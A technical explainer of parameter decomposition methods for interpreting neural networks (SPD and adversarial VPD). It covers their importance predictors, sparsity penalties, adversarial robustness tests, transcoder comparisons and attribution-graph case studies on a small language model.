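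Bushnaq and colleagues report that, in all three of APD's toy models, SPD recovered the known mechanisms without making them too small. It also correctly decomposed two harder models, which they could not do with APD. However, each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so finding a mechanism that spans several layers requires grouping subcomponents afterwards. In the toy models, the right groups were already known.

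### Importance that depends on the rest of the text

SPD's predictors process one position at a time, which is a problem in transformers. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". If both occurrences of "bank" have the same representation, the predictor must give a subcomponent the same importance at both, even though the second "bank" probably matters more once the model reaches "manager". The problem is most obvious for the value matrix of an attention head, because a later token may attend strongly to one of two identical values and not to the other.

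Their solution is to combine information from all the tokens with a small attention layer before the predictor estimates g. They tested it on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. In the model's task, a special token appears once within a sequence and again at the end, and the model must output the token that followed its first appearance. In the first layer, the token after the special one attends to it and records that it follows the special token. In the second layer, the final token attends to the token with that record and copies its identity.

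The decomposition reflected these two stages. Each query and key matrix and the first value matrix used one subcomponent, active mostly at the positions where the stages take place. The second value matrix used 11, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith suggest that it needs several because a single direction cannot carry the identity of one token out of 128.

The masked model's output closely matched the original's, but its attention patterns in the first layer did not. Their average KL divergence from the original patterns was 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. Some of this difference may come from positions that the task never uses, but it means we cannot confirm from the output alone that the masked model works the same way as the original.

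Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, in which the model predicts that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing two of them in the first MLP layer, one active on "obe" and one on "Bryant", made "basketball" much less likely and had little effect on the golf sentence. Suppressing one active on "Woods" did the same for golf. When they reversed the question and asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still answered "Tiger Woods".

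Two sentences leave most of the network unused, and training can write new computations into the unused subcomponents instead of finding the ones the network already has. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith masked a changing subset of layers, so that training could not rely on the other subcomponents being masked too. Their count of 96 also needs careful interpretation for attention, because a head still performs a computation when all its query and key subcomponents are off. Its attention scores are then all zero, so it attends equally to every position.

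### Masks that do the most damage

Random masks proved too weak a test for language models. The interpretability company Goodfire published the third method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), in April 2026. For that work, Bushnaq and colleagues examined decompositions trained without an adversary. They could find values of r that made the masked model do worse than random guessing, even though those masks only affected subcomponents with low importance.

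VPD keeps the formula for the mask and adds a second way to choose r:

1. Predict g and start from some values of r.
2. Run the masked model and measure how far its output is from the original.
3. Compute the gradient of this error with respect to every r, and move each r in the direction that increases the error.
4. Return any r that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit, and repeat.
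5. Train the subcomponents and the predictor to reduce the error under the resulting masks.

The adversary cannot alter a subcomponent with a g of 1 and can fully control one with a g of 0. The predictor can therefore counter an attack by raising g, but this increases the penalty on g. Training also still uses random masks.

An adversary that could choose a new r for every input would be too strong. Any network that packs many computations into few neurons has some interference between them, and such an adversary could pick the masks that add up this interference on one text. Bushnaq and colleagues want to detect flaws that affect many inputs. They give the example of someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology by switching off certain subcomponents. That person applies one set of masks to every later input, so masks that cause trouble on a single unrelated text matter little.

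In evaluation, the adversary must therefore use the same r for a subcomponent on all inputs in a batch. In training, it keeps one set of r values across batches and updates them three times per batch. Because the texts change between batches, it has little opportunity to adapt the values to any one text.

VPD also replaces SPD's many small predictors with a single transformer that reads activations from every layer. It attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which makes sense because an activation may matter only if a later token uses it. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps explain.

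### Decomposing a small language model

That model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. An average of 205 had an importance above zero at each position.

The table compares the original model with several masked versions. The loss is the average negative log probability of the correct next token on new text. The last column gives the share of training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss as each masked version.

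| Masks | Validation loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random, between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| On if g is above 0, otherwise off | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| On if g is above 0.1, otherwise off | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Equal to g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| On if g is above 0.5, otherwise off | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss of 2.72 shows only that the subcomponents add up to nearly the original weights, because that version keeps all of them. Keeping only the roughly 205 with positive importance gives a loss of 2.94, which means the typical probability of the correct token is about a fifth lower than in the original model. The gap looks worse in the last column because the loss falls very slowly late in training, and the final 0.01 reduction took 18% of the compute.

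Random masks do better than switching the unimportant subcomponents off completely, which suggests that those subcomponents still contribute as a group. A threshold of 0.1 is almost as good as a threshold of 0, so subcomponents with very small importance values add little.

The adversarial results are less reassuring. For 128 sequences of 512 tokens, Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the masked model's predictions diverged from the original's after different numbers of attack steps:

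| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

These masks all left the fully important subcomponents untouched. After 20 steps, the masked model still produced text that made some sense. After 160, its predictions diverged from the original model's by 25.3. If the figures use natural logarithms, a uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens would diverge by at most 10.8, so the masked model must have given much less probability than a uniform guess would to tokens the original model predicted.

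### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition should not have to survive every possible attack. They base this on theoretical models of networks with more circuits than neurons. In these models, most circuits are inactive at any moment, but each inactive circuit still adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels out.

Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each change a logit by 0.001, half of them upwards and half downwards. Their total effect is zero when all are present, and random masks leave a typical error of about 0.03. An adversary that keeps every upward change and removes every downward one shifts the logit by 5. The random error grows with the square root of the number of circuits, while the worst case grows linearly, so the gap widens in larger networks.

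A completely robust decomposition would have to count all 10,000 circuits as important, so it would no longer give a short description of what the network is doing. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the inactive circuits are somewhat involved, but they think a much shorter description is usually worth losing accuracy in extremely rare cases. In their view, the decomposition needs to withstand the ablations people would realistically perform on the inputs they care about.

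Too little robustness is also a problem, because explanations of single texts then do not combine into an explanation of the model. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one text and a second set explains it on another, switching on both sets should still give the right output on both texts. Bushnaq and colleagues say they do not know how much robustness this requires or whether their decomposition has enough, and they expect that much more is achievable.

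The argument about noise does not fully explain the collapse at 160 steps. The evaluation already requires the adversary to use the same r on 128 sequences, which is meant to stop it from exploiting noise in individual inputs. Damage this large could therefore point to the systematic flaws that the test is supposed to detect. One could check this by applying the masks found on one batch to new text. If the divergence stayed high, noise specific to the first batch could not be the cause.

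### Computations spread across heads

VPD provides some evidence for the idea that motivated decomposing weights. In the second attention layer (numbered layer 1), no query or key subcomponent had all its weight in one head. Weights spread across heads do not prove that the computation is spread across them too, so Bushnaq and colleagues looked at how the subcomponents interact.

One head in this layer attends mainly to the previous token, and circuit researchers usually treat such a head as a unit. The largest query and key subcomponents each have more weight in this head than in any other, but they also have substantial weight in other heads. They are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Together they raise attention to nearby tokens much more than to distant ones, both in this head and in several others. Patching this head alone would therefore have captured only part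 of the mechanism.

Bushnaq and colleagues also use gradient attributions at this stage to trace how subcomponents influence each other. They acknowledge that these estimates still have the usual problems with saturated attention.

### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative to VPD for finding small parts is the transcoder, a wide substitute for an MLP layer that learns to reproduce the layer's output with only a few active units. A cross-layer transcoder is similar, but each unit can add to the output of several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their model with each kind of substitute and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts.

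VPD had the lowest loss at a given level of sparsity, whether sparsity was measured by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP layer or the total number of active weights. But VPD had been trained to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's activations, which favours VPD on a test of the final output. With matched training objectives, VPD no longer had the lowest loss in every comparison, though it held up better when the evaluation used a different objective from the training.

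Transcoders and VPD differed more clearly when the number of available parts changed. Transcoders tend to replace one general unit with several narrower ones when more units are available, so the number of units used rose almost in proportion to the number available. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, by this test's count, whether it had half as many available as in the main experiment or four times as many.

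The masks are the reason for this. Suppose VPD split one subcomponent into ten near-copies, each important on a different group of texts. On any one text, nine of the copies would count as unimportant, and random or adversarial masks would switch some of them on. The combined output would then be too large, so the split would increase the error. Splitting a transcoder unit doesn't cause this error, because unused units stay off.

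Bushnaq and colleagues compared how coherent the parts were by asking a language model to find the odd one out among several texts that activated the same part and one that did not. When they ignored importance values below 0.1, VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder units and better than the units of transcoders trained on the model's final output. Without that cut-off, VPD scored much lower.

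Bushnaq and colleagues also tried editing the model through a single subcomponent that was important when the model was about to complete an emoticon. Changing the subcomponent's output direction by hand made the model predict the letter "o" after the opening colon. A conventional fine-tuning method made the same change with fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. With only ten examples, fine-tuning disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but unrelated text more. The researchers chose this behaviour because few subcomponents seemed to be involved in it, so the result may not carry over to abilities that depend on many.

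## How sparsity penalties over inputs and positions select components

VPD's training loss penalizes every importance value above zero, and the form of this penalty determines which subcomponents a researcher studies. Older methods also penalize the use of components, but they learn one mask for a whole task.

### One mask for a whole task

Subnetwork probing, which Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush introduced in 2021, gives each weight of a trained network a mask value z and learns which weights to keep. The developers of ACDC later adapted it to attention heads and other nodes. Training minimises this sum:

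loss of the masked network on the task + λ · (number of nonzero masks)

The second term is the L0 of the mask, and λ is the price of keeping one component. The count changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and training cannot use it. A smooth surrogate, the hard concrete distribution, solves this:

1. Give each component an adjustable number φ.
2. Draw a random u between 0 and 1 and compute s = σ((ln u − ln(1 − u) + φ) / β), where β is usually 2/3.
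3. Stretch the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1.
4. Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The result is z.

Because of step 4, z is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. The probability that z is nonzero is σ(φ + β ln 11), or about σ(φ + 1.6), which changes smoothly with φ. It is 83% at φ = 0 and 3% at φ = −5. The sum of these probabilities over all components is the expected number of nonzero masks, which replaces the count.

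Edge pruning, which Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies such masks to edges. The user chooses the share of edges to remove, and training adjusts the strength of the penalty to reach that share.

If the components' effects add up, a task-level mask keeps a component when removing it would raise the average loss by more than λ. Suppose λ is 0.03. Removing component A raises the loss by 2 on 1% of prompts and has no effect on the rest, so the average loss rises by 0.02. Removing component B raises the loss by 0.05 on every prompt. The mask keeps B and drops A, even though A is essential on the prompts where the model uses it.

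Bushnaq and colleagues instead object that these methods use the learned mask itself as the ablation. At φ = −5, for instance, 97% of draws switch the component off completely, so training rarely tests the network with that component partly on. They think the resulting subnetworks are very unlikely to survive partial or adversarial ablation, but they infer this from how the masks are trained and did not test any task-level mask.

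### A separate charge at every position

SPD and VPD charge for a subcomponent only where it is important. In VPD, the importance minimality loss is:

importance minimality loss = (1 / BT) · Σ over texts, positions and subcomponents of gᵖ

Here B is the number of texts in a batch, T is the number of positions in each text, and g is the causal importance value of one subcomponent at one position. With the same λ of 0.03, the penalty on component A would now be 0.03 on 1% of prompts, an average of 0.0003, and keeping the component would reduce the loss by 0.02. The penalty no longer removes a component just because it is rarely important.

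The selected components also depend on which outputs the masked model has to reproduce. In the toy task of Christensen and Smith, where the model must output the token that followed an earlier special token, training compared only the final prediction. A subcomponent's benefit therefore outweighed its sparsity penalty only at positions that helped with that prediction. In the second layer, for example, the value matrix had active subcomponents only at the token to be copied. However, the one subcomponent of the first layer's key matrix was also active at about 18% of the unrelated positions. A key can matter by keeping attention away from its position, which may be why the penalty did not remove the subcomponent there.

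VPD requires the masked model to match the original model's predictions at every position. A subcomponent may therefore be important for predicting the next token at its own position or for a prediction hundreds of tokens later, and its importance value does not distinguish the two.

### What the exponent does

The exponent p determines whether the penalty is lower for a few large values or for many small ones:

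| Exponent | One value of 1 | Four values of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| p = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 0.4 | 1 | 2.30 |

As p approaches 0, the penalty approaches L0, so the third column approaches 4.

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues explain why the penalty on importance values does not reward splitting a necessary subcomponent, although the first row seems to reward splitting one into four weaker ones. If training splits the subcomponent into two parts, the network still needs both, so each has an importance of about 1 and the penalty doubles. This assumes that each part matters enough on its own to keep its value near 1. Penalties on the activations of sparse autoencoders do reward splitting when p is above 1, because four copies of a feature can each carry a quarter of its activation. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the penalty on importance values does reduce those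 values when p is above 1.

The slope of the penalty shows how hard it pushes on a value of a given size. The slope is p · gᵖ⁻¹:

| Importance value | Slope at p = 2 | Slope at p = 1 | Slope at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 1 | 100 |

With p = 2, the penalty pushes a value toward zero less strongly as the value shrinks, so small values stay above zero. Lowering p to 0.4 makes the push very strong near zero and weak near 1, so the values end up either at exactly 0 or close to 1.

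How this plays out depends on the reconstruction error on the other side of the balance. In the earlier case of a single subcomponent under random masks, the average squared error was A(1 − g)², where A is one third of the squared effect of removing the subcomponent. Adding a penalty of λgᵖ and minimising the sum gives the importance value that training should settle on:

| A / λ | Best g at p = 2 | Best g at p = 1 | Best g at p = 0.4 |
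|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

With p = 2, the weak subcomponent in the first row still has a value of 0.20, and the strong one in the last row reaches only 0.80. With p = 0.4, the values are much closer to 0 or 1.

### Why p starts at 2

A low exponent can also trap a strong subcomponent at 0. The strong subcomponent in the last row has a best value of 0.95 at p = 0.4, but if its value falls below about 0.007, the push towards zero exceeds the pull from the reconstruction error, and training drives it to 0. This doesn't happen with p = 2, because the sum then has only one minimum.

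Early in training this would be a serious problem, since the subcomponents are still arbitrary and the predictor has not yet learned which ones matter. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore lower p in a straight line over the whole run:

p(t) = 2.0 − 1.6 · t / t_max

The run took 400,000 steps, so p fell to 1 at step 250,000. Before that point, the penalty is lower for several partial values than for one full value with the same total. Afterward, the single full value has the lower penalty. The number of active subcomponents starts high and falls throughout the run, so an early count is a poor estimate of the final one.

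The predictor's output function can also bring back discarded subcomponents. It clips the raw prediction to the range from 0 to 1, and a clipped prediction would normally receive no gradient. When the raw prediction is below 0, Bushnaq and colleagues let through 1% of the gradient from the reconstruction losses, but only if it would raise the prediction. A subcomponent at 0 can then recover if the masked model keeps making errors without it, although its prediction still has to rise through the steep part of the penalty.

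### Two computations in one subcomponent

The importance minimality loss cannot separate two unrelated computations that share a rank-one matrix. Two computations can share one whenever both respond to the same direction or both write to the same direction, because the sum of their matrices then still has rank one.

Suppose a batch has 16 positions, and a subcomponent performs one computation at four of them and a second at four others. The subcomponent is important at eight positions, so its penalty is 8/16 = 0.5. Splitting it into two subcomponents, one for each computation, gives a total penalty of 4/16 + 4/16, which is also 0.5. If the network ever needs both computations at the same position, the split version has a higher penalty.

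Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions, where certain subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activation pointed strongly along the subcomponent's input direction and the other when it pointed strongly the opposite way. They also cite a theoretical network with 64 rank-one circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide. Its circuits form groups of eight that share their input or output neurons, so each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. Only one circuit is active at a time, so separating the eight would not lower the importance minimality loss.

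VPD therefore adds the frequency minimality loss. Let s be the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over every position in the batch. If all its values are 0 or 1, s is the number of positions where it is important. The two losses are then:

importance minimality loss = (1 / BT) · Σ over subcomponents of s

frequency minimality loss = (1 / BT) · Σ over subcomponents of s · log₂(1 + s)

The second grows slightly faster than s. In the example:

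| Arrangement | Importance minimality | Frequency minimality |
|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent, important at 8 positions | 0.5 | (8/16) · log₂ 9 = 1.58 |
| Two subcomponents, important at 4 positions each | 0.5 | 2 · (4/16) · log₂ 5 = 1.16 |

Splitting now lowers the loss by 0.42. In the published run, the second loss has half the weight of the first, so the total loss is 1.29 with one subcomponent and 1.08 with two.

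A little overlap can reverse this. If the two computations are needed at five positions each and share two of them, the combined subcomponent is still important at eight positions and its penalty is still 1.29, while separate subcomponents would have a total penalty of 1.43. If they are needed at five and four positions and share only one, the combined penalty is again 1.29, but the separate penalty is slightly lower, at 1.26. Whether two computations end up as one subcomponent or two therefore depends on how often they occur together in the training text, even if the weights that perform them are the same.

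### The effect of batch size

The penalty depends on the batch size because the logarithm contains a count over the batch rather than a share of positions. If a subcomponent is important at half of all positions, its frequency minimality loss is 1.58 in a batch of 16 positions. The published run used 64 texts of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions, so the same subcomponent's loss would be 7.00.

Its coefficients were 0.0002 for importance minimality and 0.0001 for frequency minimality. Together they set an average charge for each use of a subcomponent, where a use is one position with an importance of 1:

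| Share of positions where it is important | Uses per batch | Charge per use, in units of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| One position in the batch | 1 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 33 | 7.1 |
| 1% | 328 | 10.4 |
| 10% | 3,277 | 13.7 |
| Every position | 32,768 | 17.0 |

Doubling the batch size adds almost exactly 1 to the last column for all but the rarest subcomponents. Canceling this increase would require halving the importance minimality coefficient, from 0.0002 to 0.0001, and quadrupling the batch size would require a coefficient of 0. Yet Bushnaq and colleagues do not include batch size among the settings they expect to adjust for a new model.

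A larger batch mainly raises the penalty on every use and has much less effect on the incentive to split. In a very large batch, splitting the example subcomponent would reduce the penalty by 0.5 instead of 0.42.

The frequency term also made up most of the combined penalty, which was 1,102 at the end of training. One fully important subcomponent per position adds 1 to the importance term, so with about 205 active subcomponents per position, that term can account for only about a fifth of the total.

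### An argument from description length

Bushnaq and colleagues chose the logarithm mostly by trial and error, but they also give a theoretical reason for it. A subcomponent that the network uses more often must be stored more precisely, so describing it takes more bits. The argument runs as follows:

1. Store each subcomponent with b bits of precision. The rounding error is then about a₁ · 2⁻ᵇ, for some constant a₁.
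2. Assume that a small error δ does no harm where the subcomponent is unimportant. Where it is important, assume that δ raises the KL divergence from the original model by about a₂δⁿ, with the same a₂ and n for every subcomponent and every position.
3. Over a batch with s uses, the total harm is s · a₂ · (a₁ · 2⁻ᵇ)ⁿ. Require this to stay below a fixed limit ε.
4. Take logarithms and solve for b:

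b > (1/n) · log₂ s + constant

5. Describing the computation at one position means describing every subcomponent it uses. Summed over the batch, a subcomponent with s uses therefore adds about s · b bits, which contains a term proportional to s · log₂ s.

With n = 2, a subcomponent that the network uses 16 times as often needs two more bits of precision.

The second step matters most. In a real model, a rounding error in a subcomponent that affects every later layer probably does more harm than one in a subcomponent that slightly adjusts the probability of a comma. The loss also applies the same penalty to subcomponents of different sizes. One from an MLP matrix in this model has 3,840 numbers, while one from an attention matrix has 1,536, so at equal precision the first would take 2.5 times as many bits to describe. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that the form of this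 loss is optimal.

### What the penalties selected

The penalties left 9,972 subcomponents live, which means that their average importance was above one in a million. The 205 or so active at each position make up 2.1% of these, or between eight and nine for each of the 24 matrices, whose rank can be as high as 768. They were not spread evenly over the layers:

| Layer | Live subcomponents | Active per position |
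|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

Layer 1 has the fewest live subcomponents and the fewest active ones, but its MLP subcomponents showed particularly many interactions with one another, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a possible sign that its decomposition is "somewhat pathological". A low count may mean that the method found a few general mechanisms or that it failed to separate many specific ones.

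If the importance minimality coefficient is too high, the decomposition no longer reproduces the model's output. If it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. If the frequency minimality coefficient is low, the decomposition tends to have fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. Raising this coefficient also makes the decomposition sparser overall, so the importance coefficient may need to be lower. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend starting with the frequency coefficient at half the importance coefficient.

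In SPD, subcomponents split spuriously when the importance minimality coefficient was high. The later work traced most of this splitting not to the penalty itself but to the predictor's output function, which could return slightly negative values and so create negative masks. The splitting largely disappeared with a function that never goes below zero.

### Pruning for a single prediction

Two hundred subcomponents per position are still too many to study by hand, and most of them have nothing to do with any one prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore optimise a new set of importance values for a single prompt:

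1. Run the trained predictor on the prompt and list the subcomponents with an importance above 0 at each position. Fix all others at 0.
2. Give each listed subcomponent its own adjustable importance value at that position, starting from the predicted one.
3. Choose a target token, such as "her" after "The princess lost", and measure the masked model's loss on that token alone.
4. Adjust the importance values to reduce this loss plus the importance minimality loss, now with p = 0.3. The weights and subcomponents stay fixed.
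5. Keep every subcomponent whose value is still above 0.

In the main version, the loss in step 3 puts half its weight on random masks and half on adversarial ones. The adversary controls only the subcomponents listed in step 1, because with a single prompt it could otherwise exploit noise from thousands of inactive subcomponents. A simpler version uses the importance values themselves as masks, much as the task-level methods do.

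The loss on the target token falls whenever the token's probability rises, even above its value in the original model, so the optimisation favours removing subcomponents that support other continuations. Bushnaq and colleagues mention an alternative loss, the KL divergence from the original predictions at that position, which would penalise overshooting the original probability.

### Scoring edges between subcomponents

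The pruned subcomponents are the nodes of an attribution graph, and gradients supply the edges. Let a be a subcomponent's activation, which is the product of its input direction V and the incoming activation vector. The score of an edge is:

score of edge from source to target = (∂a_target / ∂a_source)* · a_source · g_source

The asterisk means the backward pass blocks the gradient at every subcomponent except the source. This removes indirect routes, so the score covers only the source's direct effect on the target, even if several layers lie between them. The product of gradient and activation is the usual first-order estimate, and multiplying it by the importance value removes sources that are unnecessary to the network. If the gradient is 0.4 and the activation is 5, the score is 2 when the source's importance is 1 and 0 when its importance is 0.

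To summarize the whole dataset, Bushnaq and colleagues add up these scores over all texts and valid pairs of positions, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. The sign of such a score is also partly arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both U and V leaves a subcomponent's matrix unchanged but flips the sign of its activation and of every edge that enters it.

A second version replaces the target's activation with its absolute value before the backward pass. Suppose the source contributes +1 on a text where the target's activation is 2, and −1 on another where it is −2. The signed total is 0, but the second version gives 2, because the source pushes the target's activation further from 0 both times. Contributions can still cancel in this version. If the target's activation is 2 on both texts and the contributions are +1 and −1, the result is again 0, so Bushnaq and colleagues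 are not quite right to describe it as measuring total influence irrespective of sign.

A third version divides the signed total by the product of the sum of the source's importance values and the root mean square of the target's activation. Suppose two sources feed a target whose root mean square is 2. The first is fully important at 100 positions and has a total of 50, which becomes 50 / (100 × 2) = 0.25. The second is fully important at two positions and has a total of 4, which becomes 4 / (2 × 2) = 1. The second source therefore ranks higher by influence per use, despite its smaller total.

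None of these scores describes how the target's activation depends on its sources. Bushnaq and colleagues call their explanations incomplete because nobody could compute the model's output from an attribution graph alone.

### Two case studies

They applied the method to two behaviours. The first is choosing a pronoun after "The princess lost" or "The prince lost". The second is closing an angle bracket after a prompt that contains an opening bracket, the letter u, a comma and the letter v. The numbers in brackets are the coefficients of the importance minimality loss:

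| Prediction | Probability in the original model | Subcomponents kept with random and adversarial masks | Subcomponents kept with importance values as masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her" after "lost" | 0.586 | 150 (0.09) | 6 (1.0) |
| "his" after "lost" | 0.512 | 160 (0.05) | 6 (1.0) |
| Closing bracket after v | 0.547 | 158 (0.05) | 14 (0.1) |
| Closing bracket after u | 0.119 | 162 (0.1) | not reported |

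In the graph for "her", the strongest edge into the output comes from an attention output subcomponent in the last layer. Removing this subcomponent from the original model changes the top prediction to "his". Its strongest edges lead back to a value subcomponent at "princess", then to the first layer's MLP and the word itself. This route seems to carry the information that the subject is female. The attention that moves this information forward is not specific to gender, because its query and key subcomponents are active on almost every token.

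The second-strongest edge is part of a route that starts from the verb "lost", in which MLP subcomponents respond to the verb and raise the probability that a pronoun comes next. One subcomponent in the first route responds to both women's names and scientific text, so the frequency minimality loss did not separate all unrelated roles.

The graph for "his" shares 95 subcomponents with the graph for "her", at the same positions, but lacks the route that carries femaleness. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the small "his" graph, the model predicted "his", which suggests that the male pronoun is the default.

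The small graph for "her" consists almost exactly of the main subcomponents in the two strongest routes. With its six values as masks, the probability of "her" is 0.895, well above the original 0.586. It even works on "The lady lost". However, the six do not account for the whole computation:

| Masks applied | "her" with 150 subcomponents | "her" with 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Importance values | 1.000 | 0.895 |
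| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

A third graph, pruned with only random masks, kept 14 subcomponents and also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the small graphs leave out the parts of the model that suppress other continuations. They expect the same fault in most published work that finds subnetworks by masking without an adversary.

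The adversarial test supports this conclusion, but the difference in graph size is harder to interpret. For the pronouns, the penalty coefficient was 11 to 20 times as high in the small graphs as in the large ones, while the total weight on the target token was the same. A stronger penalty alone would make a graph smaller. For the bracket, the coefficients differed only by a factor of two, but the sizes differed by a factor of 11, so the masks probably matter a great deal.

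Bushnaq and colleagues also treat it as a warning sign that the small graphs predict the target better than the original model does. The large graphs do this too, with a probability of 1.000 for "her" under their own importance values. The loss on the target token rewards this overshoot, so the overshoot does not show whether a graph is faithful.

The bracket prompt gives the clearest direct evidence that non-adversarial masks can be misleading. Removing the graph's layer 1 attention output subcomponents from the original model at the position of v lowers the probability of a closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Under adversarial masks, the same removal in the large graph lowers it to 0.021. With the graph's importance values as masks, the probability stays at about 1.000, wrongly suggesting that these subcomponents have no effect.

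Removing the graph's attention output subcomponents in layer 2 at the same position lowers the probability to 0.02, but the model still predicts some kind of closing bracket, and the probability of a round one rises from 0.079 to 0.279. Layer 2 therefore seems to carry the information about which kind of bracket is open. The two layers work at least partly in sequence, because layer 1's output helps trigger a query in layer 2 for an opening bracket.

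Two MLP subcomponents have the largest edges into the output. Removing one lowers the probability to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. These tests confirm the strongest edges but not the other 150 or so nodes, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain the complete graphs. Even the 150 subcomponents for "her" do not fully account for the prediction, since the adversary can still lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443.

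### Real parts or the analyst's choice

A sparse result could reflect the network's structure or only the penalty that the researcher put on each component. In toy models with known mechanisms, the penalties recovered the right components, so they can find real structure where it is sharply defined. The language model's mechanisms are not known, so its results can't be checked in the same way.

The best evidence for real structure is that VPD uses about the same number of subcomponents however many it has available. The number active per position and the reconstruction error also stayed about the same. But those runs varied only the capacity, so they show that extra capacity does not add parts at a given sparsity coefficient. A different coefficient would give a different count. One could test this by training with a range of coefficients. If the network had a definite set of parts, the count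 should stay flat over some of the range.

Bushnaq and colleagues think subcomponents affect the output to different degrees, so they do not expect a single correct cut-off. In their view, the more a researcher values a short description, the more subcomponents it makes sense to drop. They suggest training a predictor of the cut-off at which each subcomponent should disappear, so that one decomposition could provide both short and detailed descriptions.

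Repeated runs test the parts themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with five random seeds, matched each part in one run to the most similar part in another, and averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for transcoders:

| Parts compared | Average similarity of the best match |
|---|---|
| VPD input directions (V) | 0.52 |
| VPD output directions (U) | 0.48 |
| VPD subcomponents as whole matrices | 0.28 |
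| The same matrices before training | 0.01 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |

The similarity of 0.28 is far above the level before training, so the runs find related structure, but most subcomponents have no close counterpart in another run with identical penalties. Matching a whole matrix is harder than matching one direction because both U and V have to match. Even so, the separate directions also match much less closely across runs than those of transcoders trained in the usual way.

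This also weakens one piece of evidence that VPD does not split its parts. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in the largest one, compared with 57.0% for transcoders. But if many VPD subcomponents have no match at all in another run, that alone would keep the percentage low.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much consistency to expect, because networks may contain so much redundancy that many different decompositions are equally faithful. They also point out that their losses measure the length of a description of the weights a network uses. This is only a proxy for what they want to minimize, the length of a description of the computation. They know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

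Grouping subcomponents into larger components involves another price. A clustering step charges log₂ k bits for naming one of k components and a further amount, α, for each rank-one matrix inside it. If two subcomponents are important equally often, merging them lowers the total cost when:

α < (c / (1 − c)) · (log₂ k) / 2

Here c is the probability that one subcomponent is important when the other is. With k = 10,000, an α of 6.6 merges pairs that occur together more than half the time, and an α of 60 raises that threshold to about 90%. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and mostly interpreted the subcomponents without grouping them.
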